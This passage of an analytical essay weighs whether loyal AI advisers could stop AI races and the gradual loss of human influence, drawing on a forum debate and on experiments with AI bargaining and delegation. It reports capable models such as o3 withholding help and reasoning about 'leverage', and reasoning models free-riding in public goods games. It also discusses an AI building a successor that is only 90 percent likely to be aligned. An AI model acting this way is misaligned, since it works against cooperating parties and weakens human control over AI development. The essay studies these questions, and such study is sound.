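The paper recommends AI delegates that can argue for people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI's influence will work only if countries coordinate. Otherwise, a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may lose ground to countries whose citizens have little influence.

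Greenblatt conceded that good advice might not solve problems that require coordination. He was also willing to suppose that power among people would become extremely unequal and that industry would destroy most of the natural world. He asked why any of this would make people lose control of their AI representatives. He may well be right that it wouldn't. But a group whose representative protects its wealth while industry ruins the land around it has lost its say over the direction of technology, even though it has kept its share of resources.

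One of Greenblatt's opponents imagined two competing teams, one that asks its AI for as much power as possible and one that asks for the same but insists that people stay in charge. The opponent predicted that the first team would win. Greenblatt replied that a loyal AI could compete just as hard for the second team and let its people decide later how to use the power it gained. If the second team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it wins nearly half the time. If it has to spend a month on alignment work that succeeds half the time, its chance of winning falls to 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six.

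In both versions of this calculation, the first team advances at full speed, so the second team's loyal AI protects that team's chances of winning but does not delay the date when somebody wins.

### What better advice could fix

Some races continue because people are badly informed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm that wrongly thinks the danger is small can keep both firms racing. Trustworthy advisers could correct that mistake. They could also tell each firm that the other now has reason to slow down, which is the reassurance that firms in a trust dilemma need.

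Better forecasts can also encourage racing. If the danger is small enough, good advisers would tell both firms to race, even if everyone else would prefer a slower pace. And in a prisoner's dilemma, loyal advisers would tell both sides to race.

Knowing about a danger is not always enough either. A participant in the forum discussion compared AI advice with the reports of the UN's climate panel, which have warned governments in detail for decades. Governments have done much less than those warnings call for.

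AI can help groups find positions that most members accept. The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a group might endorse and revises them after members criticise them. More than 56 percent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were also less divided afterwards. But people give up nothing by endorsing a statement and gain nothing by breaking it later, so these results are evidence that AI can find an agreement, not that people will keep one.

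People's time still limits such systems. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator works. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

### Advice that people ignore

The difference between advising someone and acting for them matters. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. They traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player, so a good trade made both sides richer. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a Delegate made moves without asking. All three used the same language model, and players could always ignore the AI.

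In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 54 percent of the greatest possible gain. Access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points, while the Advisor added less than 1. When asked, 44 percent of players said they would choose the Advisor again and only 19 percent the Delegate. In the Advisor games, trades that players proposed with the AI's help created about a fifth more value than trades they proposed alone, but players often changed or ignored the suggestions. They tended to go back to cautious swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip.

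The Delegate's advantage is uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The AI also took about ten seconds to respond in 60-second turns, which left players less time to consider its advice. If the result holds up, groups get the benefit of good advice mainly by giving up the chance to overrule it. Greenblatt would accept that, since he thinks it is even better to let a truly aligned and capable AI decide. But delegating is a bigger step than asking for advice, and the players in this experiment mostly didn't want to do it.

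This game also leaves out the hardest part of a race. The players completed each trade immediately, so nobody had to trust a promise.

### Do smarter agents cooperate more?

The most direct evidence on Duvenaud's question comes from games between AI systems. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping their own money. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less and often became free-riders.

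*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lost nothing by helping one another, and some capable models still withheld help. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. A weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, almost never withheld help deliberately but did badly because it made mistakes.

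Other results are more encouraging. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that language models tend to cooperate more than people do. It also cites an experiment with a game that more closely resembles the problem of pace. Members of a group pay into a shared fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone risks losing whatever they kept. Groups reached the target more often when people delegated their decisions to artificial agents. But in a similar game with AI-written strategies, larger groups moved towards selfish outcomes when agents copied whichever strategy earned the most. Competition between companies could have a similar effect if customers and investors reward the adviser that wins the most for its own side.

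None of these experiments makes all the agents more capable at once while each represents a person with their own interests. The models that withheld help are also more than a year old. Free-riding is not always a failure of alignment, because an agent that keeps its owner's money out of the shared pot may be doing what a selfish owner wants.

### Why a rival can't rely on a loyal adviser

A perfectly loyal AI adviser can't give rivals credible assurances about the group it serves. If a government's AI tells a rival that the government has stopped its research, the rival learns nothing, because a loyal AI would say the same if the government were cheating. An AI that refused to lie for its group would be more useful for reaching agreements, but the group would have less reason to choose it.

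The two sides might instead use an AI inspector that neither controls and that tells each only whether the other is keeping its promise. They would have to agree on who builds it, and each would need to check that nobody had tampered with it. Better AI could make inspection cheaper, which in Gan's model lets a joint pause last longer, but this requires AI that both sides trust rather than a separate adviser for each.

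### Principals who want speed

A loyal adviser to someone who wants technology to advance quickly will help them speed it up. Some people want the wealth or glory of being first, and others want a cure for a sick relative. The adviser may point out the risk, but these people can fully understand it and still accept it.

One of Greenblatt's opponents described an honest AI that offers to build its own successor. The successor would help the owner win but would have only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and the owner says yes. If every generation takes the same risk, the chance that the first five successors are all aligned is 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

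A worldwide slowdown also needs nearly every leading developer to take the advice because, as in the unilateralist's curse, one exception can be enough to prevent it. If ten developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of listening, all ten would listen only about 35 percent of the time. A forum participant similarly argued that a race on AI oversight would continue if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop it and the other half thought that was stupid.

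Greenblatt's argument doesn't have this weakness when it concerns control over one's own property, because a shareholder who follows good advice can keep control of a company even if other companies' shareholders ignore theirs. Good advice about the pace of technology works only if others follow it too.

### Advisers for people who are not at the table

Duvenaud compared people's future position to that of monkeys whose forest lies beside a growing city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But other people and organisations care only about their own growth and keep bidding for the land, and monkeys who own shares eventually have to sell. The representatives can see what is happening but are too weak to stop it. The analogy assumes that the representatives can't earn as much as their independent competitors, which Greenblatt disputes for AI.

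Equals can also exclude each other. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, and about 42 percent of the deals did. Giving all three players better advisers would not change the rule that lets two exclude the third. If the United States and China agreed on a pace between themselves, other countries' advisers could explain what those countries were losing, but the countries might still have nothing to offer in exchange.

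The experiment also found that being represented by AI can be a handicap. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 percent less per round. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out of deals more often. The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.148 when they described it as acting for a human. The experiment held ability equal, so real AI agents might bargain well enough to make up for this.

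Groups are also unlikely to have equally good advisers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, the researchers randomly gave some people a smaller model. People with the stronger model closed about two more deals each. The median price was $12, and the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less.

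The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one. These were colleagues in a friendly market, so the stakes were low. But a country with a second-rate adviser might agree to a bad treaty without noticing, and a country that suspected its adviser was second-rate might refuse a good one.

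### A data centre that a majority can't switch off

A critic of the disempowerment argument said in the discussion that people already lack this kind of control. Even if most citizens of a democracy want a company to shut down a data centre and stop running a model, they can't reliably force it to, because the law protects the company. The critic concluded that the problem isn't new and that AI isn't obviously making it worse. Another participant replied that a large majority can pass a law if it cares enough, and that the real difficulty is unequal power among people.

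Loyal AI advisers would probably not help much. Most Americans in the Associated Press poll already thought AI was developing too fast, and it's doubtful that all they lacked was advice on how to write to Congress. An adviser could draft a bill, find a legal route and help voters organise, but the company's equally loyal adviser would look for defences and work out how to move the model elsewhere. Better advice on both sides would not change the rules that limit what a majority can do to a company. Those rules exist partly for good reasons, since a majority that could close any business at will would be dangerous too.

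### Help that comes too late

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on the problem until later, because a gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand it, and by then they will have powerful AI to help. Waiting is reasonable when the drift is slow and people can reverse it. It works less well for controlling the pace of technology, because advisers good enough to stop a race would be among the last things the race produced. If a group needs six years to prepare and its adviser becomes good enough two years before the deadline, the adviser has to help it prepare three times as fast.

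### What would change each side's mind?

Researchers could test Duvenaud's question with agents that represent real people with conflicting interests, in a game where players can secretly break agreements. They would then replace all the agents with more capable ones and see whether more groups agree to slow down and keep their agreements. If more groups do, Duvenaud should become more optimistic. If more capable agents reach fewer agreements or break more of them, good advice is a weaker remedy than the optimists hope.

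That result wouldn't refute Greenblatt's narrower claim that some people will keep control. To doubt that claim, he would need to see owners or officials with honest, capable advisers lose control of organisations they formally run, as when a board understands a decision and wants to reverse it but can't. Kulveit and colleagues would have reason to reconsider if a country used good advice to turn down a profitable use of AI, then stuck to that decision for years without losing influence while its competitors went ahead.

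The leaders of the largest AI companies already have the most capable AI systems, and several of them say they want to slow down, but their companies are still racing. This is only weak evidence that loyal advisers wouldn't solve the problem, because outsiders don't know how often these leaders ask their models for advice on the race, and the models are not yet the faithful advisers that Greenblatt has in mind.
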